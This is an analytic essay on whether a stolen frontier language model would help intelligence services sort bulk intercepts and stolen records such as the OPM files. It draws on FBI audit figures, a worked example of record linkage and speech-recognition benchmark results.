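# Large language models for sorting bulk intercepts and stolen data: would a stolen frontier model beat a domestic one?

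## What do intelligence services hold that nobody has read, and what does triage do with it?

Intelligence services collect far more communications and records than their staff can read. Much of the material comes from bulk interception, which means copying traffic from a cable, network or radio band without first choosing each target. The rest includes databases that a service has bought, borrowed from other parts of its government or stolen from a foreign government. Triage is the process of sorting this material to select the small part that a person will see. Services have long used lists of telephone numbers, keyword searches and the judgement of linguists to do this. They now also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can translate text, summarise it and pick out names.

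A handful of companies own the frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A service that cannot buy one might try to steal one. Whether the theft would improve triage depends partly on what material goes unread and where in the sorting it gets missed, and partly on how good a model the service could run without stealing one.

### Flow and trove

Intercepts arrive continuously, and many go stale within days. The FBI required its linguists to review audio from al-Qaeda cases within 12 hours of interception, as the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reported in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004). A service has to sort intercepts quickly, and it usually discards most of the traffic without storing it.

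A trove is a large body of records that a service has already stolen and stored, such as the personnel files that hackers took from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). It ages slowly because people's birthplaces and relatives do not change, so the service can work through it for months and start again when it gets a better model. Britain's agencies hold something comparable, called bulk personal datasets, which are large databases about a wide range of people. *Privacy and Security Inquiry*, a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, first disclosed them on 12 March 2015, and the committee was satisfied that the holdings were lawful. The agencies use them to identify individuals, establish links between suspects and check what they have learned elsewhere, and a stolen trove has the same uses.

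No language model can read the encrypted part of the flow. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp encrypt each message on the sender's phone and decrypt it on the recipient's, so a service that taps the cable in between copies only ciphertext, which looks like random digits without the key. Language models rely on regularities in text, and a sound cipher leaves none, so neither a frontier model nor a cheap one can get anything from such a message. Somebody may find a flaw in the cipher, steal the key, or plant software on the phone to copy the message before it is sent, but that work is separate from triage. In Britain, a specialist unit inside the signals intelligence agency decrypts seized media, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's full report (2015). A model can still work on ordinary phone calls, some radio traffic, unencrypted mail, whatever comes off a hacked device, and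 often the metadata of encrypted messages, meaning who contacted whom and when. A stolen trove is usually readable, because the thief copied it from a system whose own staff needed to read it.

### How much goes unread

The best-known figure comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In *The National Security Agency*, a statement of 9 August 2013 after Edward Snowden's leaks, it put the internet's traffic at 1,826 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The NSA wrote that it "touches" about 1.6% of this traffic and selects 0.025% of what it touches for review, and that its analysts look at 0.00004% of the world's traffic.

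Multiplying those percentages gives 0.0004%, ten times the stated result, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The NSA repeated the smaller figure in its *Joint Statement* with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on a newspaper report about NSA surveillance. The stated share comes to about 0.7 terabytes a day and the recalculated one to about 7. Even 0.7 terabytes of plain text would fill hundreds of millions of pages, so "look at" can hardly mean that somebody read it all. A share of bytes also differs from a share of messages, because video makes up much of internet traffic and almost none of it interests an analyst.

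The British account explains the sorting better but gives fewer numbers, because nearly all of them are blacked out in the published version. Internet traffic runs over roughly 100,000 "bearers", separate channels within fibre-optic cables. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tapped a small share of them, chosen for the likely value of what they carried. The Intelligence and Security Committee described two main systems. One compared the traffic with a list of identifiers belonging to known targets, kept what matched and discarded the rest. The other ran on fewer channels and used rules to discard most of the traffic, then searched the remainder with combinations of three or four criteria. Analysts saw the hits in a list, much like search-engine results, and opened a few.

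The committee called it "striking" that analysts never looked at the vast majority of the items GCHQ had already tied to a specific target, because there were too few analysts. This is probably the most important fact in the account for language models, since the unread items were already in storage, had passed a filter and concerned people the agency cared about. Channel 4's *Does GCHQ really only use 'a fraction' of its data?* questioned the committee's more reassuring claim that GCHQ tapped only a small share of the internet, because a few channels could carry most of the UK's traffic. If that is right, there is even more unread material.

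A count in hours has to come from the FBI, whose translation programme the Justice Department's Inspector General audited three times. The 2005 figures come from the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005). The 2009 figures come from summaries of the audit on Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, and in *FBI's lack of translators*, on the blog of the translation agency Transpanish.

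| Audit | Period of collection | Audio collected (hours) | Unreviewed (hours) | Share unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | October 2001 to December 2003 | 1,675,268 | 499,611 | 30% |
| July 2005 | October 2001 to March 2005 | 2,589,918 | 707,742 | 27% |
| October 2009 | October 2002 to September 2008 | about 4.8 million | about 1.2 million | about 25% |

The FBI planned on one full-time linguist reviewing 1,000 hours of audio or 50,000 pages of text a year. At that rate, the 2005 backlog would have taken one linguist about 708 years, and the counterterrorism and counterintelligence material collected in fiscal 2004 alone about 820. The bureau had 1,338 linguists in March 2005. Most were contractors, who averaged 29 hours a week on counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases, and the bureau's linguists also worked on criminal investigations and interviews. So the FBI was short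 some hundreds of linguists in particular languages, and it could not find them. Fine (2010), in *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, told Congress that the number of linguists had fallen to 1,298 by September 2008, that hiring a contract linguist took about 19 months, and that in fiscal 2008 the bureau met its hiring target in only 2 of 14 critical languages. GCHQ's shortage seems different in kind, because no plausible amount of hiring would let people read the vast majority of what they were leaving unopened.

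It is unclear how much of the backlog was worth reviewing. The FBI told the auditors in 2005 that its systems could not reliably filter out noise and unintelligible sound, and that in many counterintelligence cases it deliberately stored audio and translated it only if other information pointed to it. It could not say how much of the backlog this explained. The FBI and the auditors disagreed most about counterterrorism audio. The bureau's raw data showed the unreviewed total growing from about 8,600 hours in fiscal 2003 to nearly 47,000 through fiscal 2008, but the FBI reduced that to 4,770 by removing duplicates, closed cases and recordings only in English. Inspector General Fine thought the true figure was somewhere between the two.

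The Department of Justice (2010) replied that the FBI reviewed more than 99% of its counterterrorism audio. It said the real gap was in counterintelligence, the monitoring of foreign spies, which made up over 80% of the FBI's national-security audio and which the FBI lacked the resources to cover. That seems a fair reading of the numbers. It means that the FBI had ranked most of the unreviewed audio as low priority, and a machine that reviewed all of it would find less per hour than the linguists did.

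Some failures had nothing to do with reading, and a better model would not fix them. In April 2004, 36% of the al-Qaeda recordings that field offices forwarded to the FBI's central translation unit took longer than 12 hours to arrive, and three of eight offices tested had al-Qaeda sessions that the storage system might have deleted before anyone heard them. All of these figures predate language models, but the sorting was already partly automatic. The FBI left 14.2 million of 46 million electronic files unreviewed, and the Department of Justice defended this by pointing to software that chose which files a person should review.

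### One call, step by step

In an invented example, a man in a port city calls a number abroad at 9:40 p.m. and talks for four minutes in a regional dialect, with a television on in the room. He says that Sami has the papers, that the machine leaves on Thursday, and that the doctor wants his money the old way.

The service selects the call before interpreting its content. Its equipment compares the two telephone numbers with its list, which includes the foreign one because it belongs to a shipping agent under investigation. If neither number had been on the list, a system like GCHQ's simpler one would have dropped the call immediately, and no model, however good, could have recovered it.

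Transcription turns the sound into text. The television drowns out part of a sentence, and the software may write a common word where the man said "Sami". Translation then puts the text into the analyst's language. A correct translation can still miss the meaning, since "the doctor" may not refer to a doctor. People who suspect that someone is listening speak cryptically, so the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General described the core of a linguist's skill as recognising coded words and the implications of what speakers leave out.

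Entity extraction marks the items that a database can store: a person called Sami, a day, a machine, some papers, and the relation that Sami has the papers. Record linkage is then used to work out which Sami this is. The phone number may match an earlier call, or a name and birth date in a stolen travel database, which would connect the intercept to stolen data. Failure at this step can have serious consequences. The NSA had intercepted some of the conversations that Khalid al-Midhar, later one of the 11 September hijackers, held with people at an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen, but according to its 2013 statement, it had neither his US number nor any sign that his phone was in San Diego.

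Ranking scores the call against everything else that came in that day. Finally, an analyst sees the call as one line in a list and decides whether to open it. If she does, she may play the original audio, ask a linguist to check the translation, add Sami's number to the selection list, or close the file.

Losses build up along this chain. If, for illustration, each of the five steps from transcription to ranking preserves 90% of the calls that matter, and their errors are independent, 59% reach the analyst. Raising one step to 98% increases that figure to 64%, and raising all five increases it to 90%. Real errors are not independent. A bad recording hurts every later step, while a call from a closely watched number may reach the analyst even if the software garbles the names. Still, it makes sense to compare a stolen model with a domestic one at each task separately, because a large advantage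 at a step that loses few calls is worth less than a small advantage at a step that loses many.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Suppose a service collects 10,000 calls in a week and 20 of them are relevant. The base rate, the share of relevant calls before any sorting, is 0.2%. The triage system flags 100 calls for the analysts, and 15 of those are relevant. Its precision, the share of flagged calls that are relevant, is 15%. Its recall, the share of relevant calls that it found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

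The service can raise recall by accepting lower precision. If it lowers the threshold so that the system flags 1,000 calls, it might catch 19 of the 20 relevant calls, which is 95% recall, but precision falls to 1.9% and the analysts have ten times as much to read. The better setting depends on how many analysts there are. The tradeoff also depends on the base rate, because when relevant items are very rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms.

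Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Analysts read what the system flags, so they soon learn how much of it is worthless, but nobody reads the rest. In the first setting, 5 of the 9,900 unflagged calls are relevant, so a random check of 1,000 would find, on average, half a relevant call. A service that switched to a stolen model would quickly notice if false alarms dropped, but it could take a long time to learn whether it was missing less. To find out, it would have to build a test set from old material whose relevance it already knew.

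### What UK agencies appear to use now

Privacy International's report *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, dated 3 November 2026, concluded that UK agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise, translate, pick out key information from large volumes of data, gauge sentiment and build profiles of people. The London campaign group said it relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do.

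Some firmer evidence comes from a 2024 statement, quoted in a companion essay by Privacy International, in which the then heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that their services used AI for work ranging from summarisation to finding key information "in a sea of data". *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, an earlier report by the London defence think tank RUSI, listed machine translation, speaker identification and the triage of bulk collection among the uses open to the agencies, and concluded that none of the uses it identified could replace human judgement. None of this shows which models the agencies run or how well they run them.

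### What a stolen model has to beat

A model's weights are the many billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored in files, and a thief would target them because anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

An intelligence service is very unlikely to send intercepts to a foreign developer's computers, even though that would let it use a frontier model without stealing one. Each query would show the developer, and perhaps its government, whom the service listens to and what it has failed to understand. The developer could also keep copies or cut the service off. Agencies with a friendly supplier have more options. For example, Privacy International cites a 2021 *Financial Times* report that Britain had contracted Amazon Web Services to host data for its intelligence agencies. A Chinese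 service can't make such an arrangement with an American AI company, so it needs a model that runs offline on its own machines.

Instead of stealing a model, a service can run one built by companies or laboratories in its own country, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Its domestic alternative is the best of these that it can run on its own machines, and the stolen model has to beat that. Comparing the stolen model with no model at all overstates what the theft adds, because the service could have had most of what language models can do for the price of the hardware.

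In the earlier example, 20 calls mattered. Suppose the analysts can read 100 flagged calls a week. If keyword search finds 6 of the 20, the domestic alternative 15 and the stolen model 17, the theft has gained the service two calls a week. Comparing the stolen model with keyword search would overstate the gain as eleven. The test is fair only if both models work on the same recordings, with the same chips and the same analysts. The result also applies only to the time of the test, because stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft, while the domestic alternative improves with every release that the service can download.

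## What has already been done with the OPM records and other stolen data?

The first reports that China was combining stolen American records date from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Most of the work they describe is joining tables, which ordinary database software does well. So for a large part of the OPM records, a stolen model would have to beat that software, which is much cheaper to run than a language model.

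### What the thieves took

OPM is the US government's personnel office, and in 2015 it also ran background checks for security clearances. That year it discovered two thefts. In the first, hackers took the personnel data of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, according to OPM's *Background Investigations Incident FAQs* (2015). In the second, they took background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for a check and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. Since 3.6 million people were in both sets, the thefts affected 22.1 million people in total.

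The personnel data included names, birth dates, home addresses and Social Security numbers, which employers, banks and the tax office use to identify Americans. The background records are much more detailed. Applicants for national-security posts fill in a long questionnaire called Standard Form 86 (SF-86), and other applicants fill in shorter ones. The forms cover where applicants have lived, studied and worked, and who their relatives and friends are. Some also cover foreign travel and contacts, illegal drug use and mental health treatment. Some records also contain what investigators learned from interviews.

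OPM first said that the stolen data included the fingerprints of about 1.1 million people. In September 2015 it raised the figure to 5.6 million, after finding archived records that nobody had analysed. *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (2015) added that federal experts thought the ability to misuse fingerprints was then limited but might grow.

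The data from the three big commercial thefts contain less about each person but cover far more people. Hackers took data on about 78.8 million people from the health insurer Anthem, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions*. The fields it lists include Social Security numbers, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, employment and income. The list mentions no diagnoses or treatments, although officials have often described the Anthem files as medical data.

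The theft from Equifax, which keeps credit records, affected about 145 million Americans, the U.S. Department of Justice said in 2020. The thieves took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, as well as the driver's licence numbers of at least 10 million people, according to *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*.

Intruders stole the guest database of Starwood, a hotel chain that Marriott bought in 2016. Marriott (2019) put the upper limit at 383 million records but could not tell how many people they covered, because many guests had more than one. About 5.25 million passport numbers were unencrypted. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, later counted 339 million guest accounts and dated the intrusion from about July 2014 to September 2018.

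### Who blamed whom

As of August 2015, the US government had not yet officially blamed anyone for the OPM or Anthem thefts (The Washington Times, 2015), although officials were privately telling reporters that both led back to the Chinese government. There was also some technical evidence. The security firm ThreatConnect had found similar software and signatures in the OPM and health-insurance intrusions, according to *US data breach is intelligence coup for China* (Lever, 2015).

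In February 2020, Barr publicly attributed all four thefts to China in a single speech. The support for that accusation varies a good deal from case to case. The Equifax indictment charges four named members of the People's Liberation Army, China's military. The Anthem indictment charges Fujie Wang and an unidentified partner, and describes them as part of a hacking group based in China, but it does not allege that the Chinese state directed them. For OPM and Marriott, the public case consists mainly of statements by senior officials. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed China for the Marriott theft on television, according to the South China Morning Post's *US believes Chinese intelligence was behind massive Marriott hack*. At around the same time, IAPP's *China allegedly behind Marriott data breach* relayed a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies had reached no final conclusion,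 though security firms had found code that Chinese hackers had used before.

China has denied responsibility for all of these breaches. After the Equifax charges, its foreign ministry said that the Chinese government and military never steal trade secrets by hacking, according to CGTN's *China says it never engages in cyber theft after U.S. charge* (2020). That statement doesn't mention personal data, which was most of what Equifax lost, but the ministry also said that China opposes every kind of cyberattack, and it accused the United States of large-scale spying.

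China's state news agency, Xinhua, wrote in December 2015 that an investigation had found the OPM theft to be a criminal case, with no state sponsor. *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"; Arrests Hackers It Says were Responsible* (Poplin, 2015) noted a Washington Post report that China had arrested a handful of people shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September. Unnamed US officials doubted that these were the right people. Others thought the hackers might have been contractors for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, who acted on their own because they knew it would want the data. If so, the Chinese and American accounts conflict less than they seem to, and the records could have reached the ministry even without state sponsorship.

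### What officials say China did with the files

In July 2015 OPM said that it had no information suggesting any misuse of the data. Seven weeks later the Los Angeles Times reported that China and Russia were cross-indexing clearance applications, airline records and medical insurance forms to identify American intelligence officers. The article, *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies* (Bennett and Hennigan, 2015), had one source on the record, William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official. Asked whether adversaries had used such information against US operatives, he answered "Absolutely", but he named no country.

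The rest came from unnamed officials, who said they had seen evidence that the Ministry of State Security had combined the OPM and Anthem files with passenger records from United Airlines. Two of them said that this kind of analysis had compromised a secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover officers. When the interviewer on PBS News Hour asked Bennett that evening what "compromised" meant, he replied that officials had evidence that China held the information and was using it, but that "we don't know exactly how". So the word may mean only that these people's names were in files that China could search.

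Foreign Policy described one suspected use in *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, published in December 2020. According to three unnamed former officials, US intelligence noticed around 2013 that China was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries. In some cases, surveillance began as soon as the officer had cleared passport control. The CIA had no direct proof of how China did it, but its officials came to believe that Chinese analysts had combined stolen travel and health data with US personnel records. Two former CIA officials, also unnamed, recalled that China's intelligence services had built databases of flights and passenger lists by about 2010. The CIA declined to comment, and the Chinese embassy did not respond.

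The dates rule out part of this explanation. The Anthem hackers moved their data to China in January 2015, the Marriott intrusion began around July 2014, and the Equifax theft came to light in 2017, so none of those files can have exposed anyone in 2013. That leaves travel records and perhaps the OPM files. A former official told the magazine that US intelligence knew of an initial OPM hack in 2012, but it is unclear when the intruders got the records. From 2010 to about 2012, China also exploited a flaw in the system CIA officers used to communicate with their agents, and it destroyed the agency's network in the country. It may have identified some of the exposed officers that way. Passenger lists and a few known names might account for much of what the CIA saw, and the OPM files might have made the same work easier later.

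US officials concluded that Russian intelligence had identified some CIA staff at the Moscow embassy, probably from a difference between the payroll payments of real diplomats and those of undercover officers. They suspected that China had passed on the OPM data. If they were right, an analyst could have found the payroll pattern with a spreadsheet. Duyane Norman, one of the few former CIA officials whom Foreign Policy names, said that the OPM theft only confirmed threats the agency already knew about.

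A later article in the same series, *Tech giants are giving China a vital edge in espionage* (syndicated in The Business Standard), reports that Chinese intelligence agencies order private companies to "condition" stolen data, including the OPM files. Conditioning makes data usable for analysts by converting formats, lining up fields and removing duplicates. Evanina said on the record that Chinese technology companies play a key role in this. An anonymous official pointed to Alibaba and Baidu, neither of which responded to the magazine. This matters for the comparison with a stolen model because both companies now develop language models. If they do condition data for the intelligence services, the services can get help with a domestic model from the engineers who built it.

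Claims that China applies AI to the files came later still. To Vima's *China Is Stealing AI Secrets to Turbocharge Spying, U.S. Says*, a Wall Street Journal article from December 2023 that the Greek newspaper republished, quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said Microsoft had seen evidence in the previous two years of someone using machine learning to combine the stolen data sets and choose targets. His example was a 2021 attack by China-linked hackers on tens of thousands of servers running Microsoft's email software, which he said was very specifically targeted. But specific targeting shows only that the attackers knew whom they wanted, and they could have learned that from an ordinary database. The attack also came more than a year before ChatGPT, so any AI used in it was probably not a large language model. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told the Journal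 that China "can" use AI to build a dossier on virtually every American, not that it has done so. No official in any of these accounts describes a language model reading the OPM records.

### Joining the files with ordinary software

The OPM, Anthem and Equifax files all contain Social Security numbers. A database program can use those numbers to match records between any two of the files, and an ordinary server should finish within hours. The Equifax thieves took data on nearly half of all Americans, so a large share of the people in the OPM files probably appear there too. A mistyped digit will prevent a match, but names and birth dates can recover most of the missed matches. A language model would be slower and make more mistakes.

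The hotel records are harder to match because neither Marriott nor the FTC lists Social Security numbers among the data taken. The SF-86 asks for a passport number, which allows exact matches for some guests, but only a small fraction of the hotel records had a readable one, and people get new numbers when they renew their passports. For everyone else, the service has to judge from details that many people share. Statisticians call this probabilistic record linkage, and Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out its standard form in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969).

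Their method compares two records on the fields they share. For each field, it takes the probability that the field would agree if both records described the same person, and divides it by the probability that the field would agree by chance if they described different people. The result is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly agreement on that field points to a match. Multiplying all the ratios by the odds of a match before any comparison gives the final odds.

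Suppose an analyst has one man's OPM record and wants to find him among about 400 million hotel records (a round figure close to Marriott's upper limit), exactly one of which is his. Before any comparison, the probability that a given hotel record belongs to him is about one in 400 million. One hotel record matches his OPM record on surname, birth date and home town. The probabilities are illustrative.

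| Field that agrees | Probability if same person | Probability if different people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.00004 | 24,500 |
| Town | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 1,600 |

The three ratios multiply to about 37 billion. Dividing that by 400 million gives final odds of about 93 to 1 that the record is his, or a probability of 99%. Without the town, the product is about 23 million and the odds fall to roughly 1 to 17. Among 400 million records, about 16 strangers would share his surname and birth date by chance (400 million × 0.001 × 0.00004), and matching the town as well rules out nearly all of them.

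The result depends heavily on the name. If one person in a hundred has the man's surname, as is roughly true of Smith in the United States, the odds when all three fields match fall to about 9 to 1. If only one in 100,000 has it, a match on surname and birth date alone gives odds of nearly 6 to 1. A different town would divide the odds by only about five, because people move house. The arithmetic also assumes that the fields are independent, which fails for twins, who share a birth date, usually a surname and often a town. Even at 93 to 1, a service that made a million links would get more than 10,000 of them wrong.

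Comparing every OPM background record with every hotel record would mean about 8 quadrillion pairs. Linkage software compares only records that already share something, such as a birth date, which with the figures above cuts the number to about 330 billion. That is still a large job, but each comparison takes only a few arithmetic operations. A language model would need far more computation to read each pair, and most pairs would describe two different people.

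Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts the pairs into three groups: links, non-links and doubtful cases for a clerk to examine. A language model could do some of the clerk's work, such as recognizing that Bill and William may be the same man, or that two spellings may come from one Chinese or Arabic name, though lists of nicknames and spelling variants already catch many of these. But no model can supply evidence that the records lack. If the hotel kept only a surname and a birth date, a frontier model would be left with the same 16 strangers as a simple program.

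A language model would probably save more time at the conditioning stage. The US government analyzed the same data to work out what China knew, and an unnamed official told the magazine that conditioning the OPM files "took us forever". Much of that work is writing small programs to convert between formats, which current models do well. But open-weight models can write these programs too, and an engineer can check the output against a sample of records, so a stolen model would save a few hours at most over an open-weight one.

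### The parts written in sentences

The case for using a language model applies only to free text outside the tables. In the OPM files, that text is mainly investigators' interview findings and applicants' explanations of their answers. OPM said that "some" records include interview findings but did not say how many. The fields that officials list for Anthem, Equifax and Marriott include nothing comparable, so of the four troves only OPM's contains much text for a model to read.

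A database query can find everyone who reported a relative in China. Suppose, though, that a former neighbour told an investigator that an applicant had been bitter about work ever since someone else got his promotion. A query can't easily find that applicant, because the neighbour may have used none of the words an analyst would think to search for, but a language model can flag the passage based on its meaning. The model could also pick up people who appear only in the text, such as an old roommate or a business partner abroad, and connect them with entries elsewhere. Running it on all the forms would cost money and produce false alarms.

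This text is also easy for a model to read. It is typed, mostly in English, and investigators and applicants are trying to be understood, unlike people on a telephone who suspect that someone is listening. A domestic model should therefore extract the plain facts about as well as a stolen one. If the stolen model has an advantage here, it is more likely to be in judging which of millions of mildly discontented people are worth approaching.

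Matching the fingerprints doesn't require a language model, because specialised software has done it for decades. The fingerprints may still be the most dangerous part of the stolen data for undercover officers, because they can identify an officer who is using a false name. Foreign Policy reported, citing former intelligence officials, that Chinese intelligence had hacked biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. A service with both that data and the OPM fingerprints could look for federal employees who had travelled under another name.

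### Call records and mailboxes

China's more recent holdings are closer to intercepts. Salt Typhoon, as Western companies and governments call it, is a group of Chinese state-linked hackers that broke into telephone and internet companies in several countries. Joseph Lin (2026), who runs the company Twenty Technologies, testified to a congressional commission in *Taking a Bigger Byte* that US authorities have said Chinese hackers in these networks sought call records and selected communications. He described their aim as staying inside the networks rather than taking one data set and leaving. That access gives an intelligence service a continuing supply of new data in addition to what it has already stored.

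Call records are also tables, so network-analysis software can find clusters and go-betweens in them without processing any language. An intelligence service can also match them to data from the older thefts, because the Anthem files link telephone numbers to names and employers. The quality of the model starts to matter with the selected communications, because using recorded calls in quantity requires transcription and often translation.

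Hackers are still stealing files. In December 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of suspected new intrusions. The AI in that headline helped the hackers break in, which is a different use from reading the files they steal.

The clearest sign of demand for machine reading comes from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government clients. Lin cites US criminal cases from 2025 in which hackers linked to i-Soon and another group worked partly on state orders and partly on their own initiative, then sold data or access to several Chinese state customers. In February 2024 an unknown person posted many of i-Soon's internal files online, including material on a product for analysing email in bulk. Sales material is poor evidence of how well the product worked, but it does suggest that i-Soon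 expected its customers to have more stolen email than they could read. Email headers can go into a table like call records, but the messages are free text, full of nicknames, attachments and references to earlier conversations, and may be in a language the analyst does not know.

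## Would a stolen frontier model transcribe intercepted speech better?

A stolen frontier model probably wouldn't transcribe intercepted speech much better than the models an intelligence service can already get. The companies that build frontier models usually offer transcription as a separate model, so a thief who copied a chatbot's weights might not get a speech recogniser. A service can also download recognisers that match the best commercial ones in English and seem to beat the American ones in Chinese. Commercial systems lead in several European languages and on long recordings, but a service could probably gain more than that by training a small model on its own intercepts.

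### How a recogniser turns sound into text

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, usually 8,000 a second on a telephone line and 16,000 in the recordings used to train most recognisers. Speech recognition software cuts the list into short slices and measures the energy at each pitch in each slice. A neural network called an encoder condenses the slices into strings of numbers that represent the sounds. In most recent designs, a second network, the decoder, then produces the text one token at a time, using both those numbers and the words it has already produced. Because the decoder has learned which words tend to follow which, it can often get a word right despite noise, but it can also produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

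These systems are small. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes an open-weight recogniser that joins an encoder with 300 million parameters (weights) to a language model with 1.7 billion. The largest open-weight language models have hundreds of times as many. A smaller version of the recogniser can transcribe 2,000 seconds of audio every second, apparently on one chip. At that speed, the 707,742 hours that the FBI had left unreviewed in 2005 would take about 15 days.

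OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all offer dedicated transcription models alongside their chatbots. Some general-purpose models also accept audio directly, including Google's Gemini and its open-weight relative Gemma 4. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives Gemma 4's transcription scores. Whether a stolen model can transcribe speech therefore depends on which company's model it is.

### Word error rate on ten words

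Suppose a caller says, "Sami has the papers and the machine leaves on Thursday." The recogniser produces "Some has the papers and machine leaves on a Thursday," with one wrong word ("Some"), one missing word ("the") and one added word ("a"). Dividing these three errors by the ten words spoken gives a word error rate of 30%. An empty transcript scores 100%, and a recogniser that adds enough words can score higher. For Chinese, which has no spaces between words, testers usually count characters instead.

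The measure gives every word equal weight. In a ten-word sentence, writing "Some" for "Sami" gives an error rate of 10% and dropping "the" twice gives 20%, but an analyst looking for Sami would much prefer the second transcript.

### Closed and open recognisers on the same recordings

The broadest comparison is *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which scored 86 automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, with results up to 27 March 2026. Open-weight and closed systems were practically tied on short English clips, but closed ones led in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and on English recordings longer than 30 seconds. Srivastav and colleagues did not know why the gap on long recordings was so large, but suggested that the companies behind the closed systems may have tuned them for such audio.

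*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) also ranked a closed system first. The licence of the best open-weight system it tested forbids commercial use, but that probably wouldn't stop an intelligence service from using it. In the Qwen Team's results, however, Alibaba's open-weight model did far better than OpenAI's and Google's models on accents, noise and Chinese dialects.

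| Speech | Best non-Chinese closed system | Best open-weight system | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short clips | 5.5% (Zoom) | 5.4% (Cohere) | 5.8% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| Five European languages | 2.7% (ElevenLabs) | 3.7% (Mistral) | 5.1% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| English, long recordings | 7.3% (ElevenLabs) | 9.7% (Cohere) | no figure | Srivastav and colleagues |
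| Iberian languages | 6.5% (ElevenLabs) | 8.1% (Meta) | 39.9% | *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* |
| English conversation, 16 accents | 23.9% (Google) | 16.1% (Alibaba) | 16.1% | Qwen Team |
| Mandarin in extreme noise | 29.1% (Google) | 16.2% (Alibaba) | 16.2% | Qwen Team |
| 22 Chinese dialects | 45.4% (OpenAI) | 15.9% (Alibaba) | 15.9% | Qwen Team |

The last three rows deserve some suspicion because Alibaba tested its own model on its own private recordings. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) give some independent support in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*. They commissioned 129 hours of new role-played English calls, so that no model could have trained on the recordings, and ran 12 open-weight recognisers on them. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest average error rate, 8.3%. They tested no closed systems.

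*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for Qwen3-ASR, based on English dictation streamed to eleven systems in October and November 2026. On recordings made in a quiet room, Qwen3-ASR had an error rate of 13.6%, against 6.9% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and 7.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe. All of the dictation came from one speaker, and a number written in words instead of digits counted as an error. Whisper, an older open-weight recogniser from OpenAI, scored 8.3% under the same rules. An intelligence service that downloaded Whisper would therefore have been within two percentage points of the best American system in its default setting.

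*Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (Alibaba Token Foundry, 2026), published in October 2026, gives results for a newer Alibaba recogniser. Its average error rate on recordings in seven East and Southeast Asian languages was 15.1%, compared with 23.1% for Meta's recogniser, 26.5% for Microsoft's and 27.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Microsoft's did slightly better on sentences read aloud in nine languages, with an error rate of 3.3% to Alibaba's 3.9%. Alibaba tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, although OpenAI was by then offering the newer GPT-Live-Transcribe. Even if Alibaba doesn't release its new model's weights, a Chinese service could presumably get the model from the company without stealing anything.

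Coverage is a bigger problem for Qwen3-ASR than accuracy. It handles 30 languages and 22 Chinese dialects, and its 39.9% on Iberian languages largely reflects languages outside that list. But a service can use several recognisers. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) introduced an open model from Meta for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no recogniser had covered before. Google's Chirp v2 covers 468, the most of any closed system that Srivastav and colleagues listed. For a rare language, the service might therefore find a recogniser only among the free ones, though it may not transcribe the language well.

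### Telephones, radios and several people at once

Most of these tests used cleaner sound than an intercept would have. Telephone audio sampled 8,000 times a second loses all sound above 4,000 hertz, which includes much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f". *Responsible ASR* (Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognisers on real customer-support calls in India. Whisper got 28.7% of the words wrong in Indian-accented English and 49.2% in Hindi. The Qwen Team measured the same model's error rate at 1.5% on clean English audiobooks. The rate on the English calls was about 19 times as high, though accent and spontaneous speech account for some of the difference.

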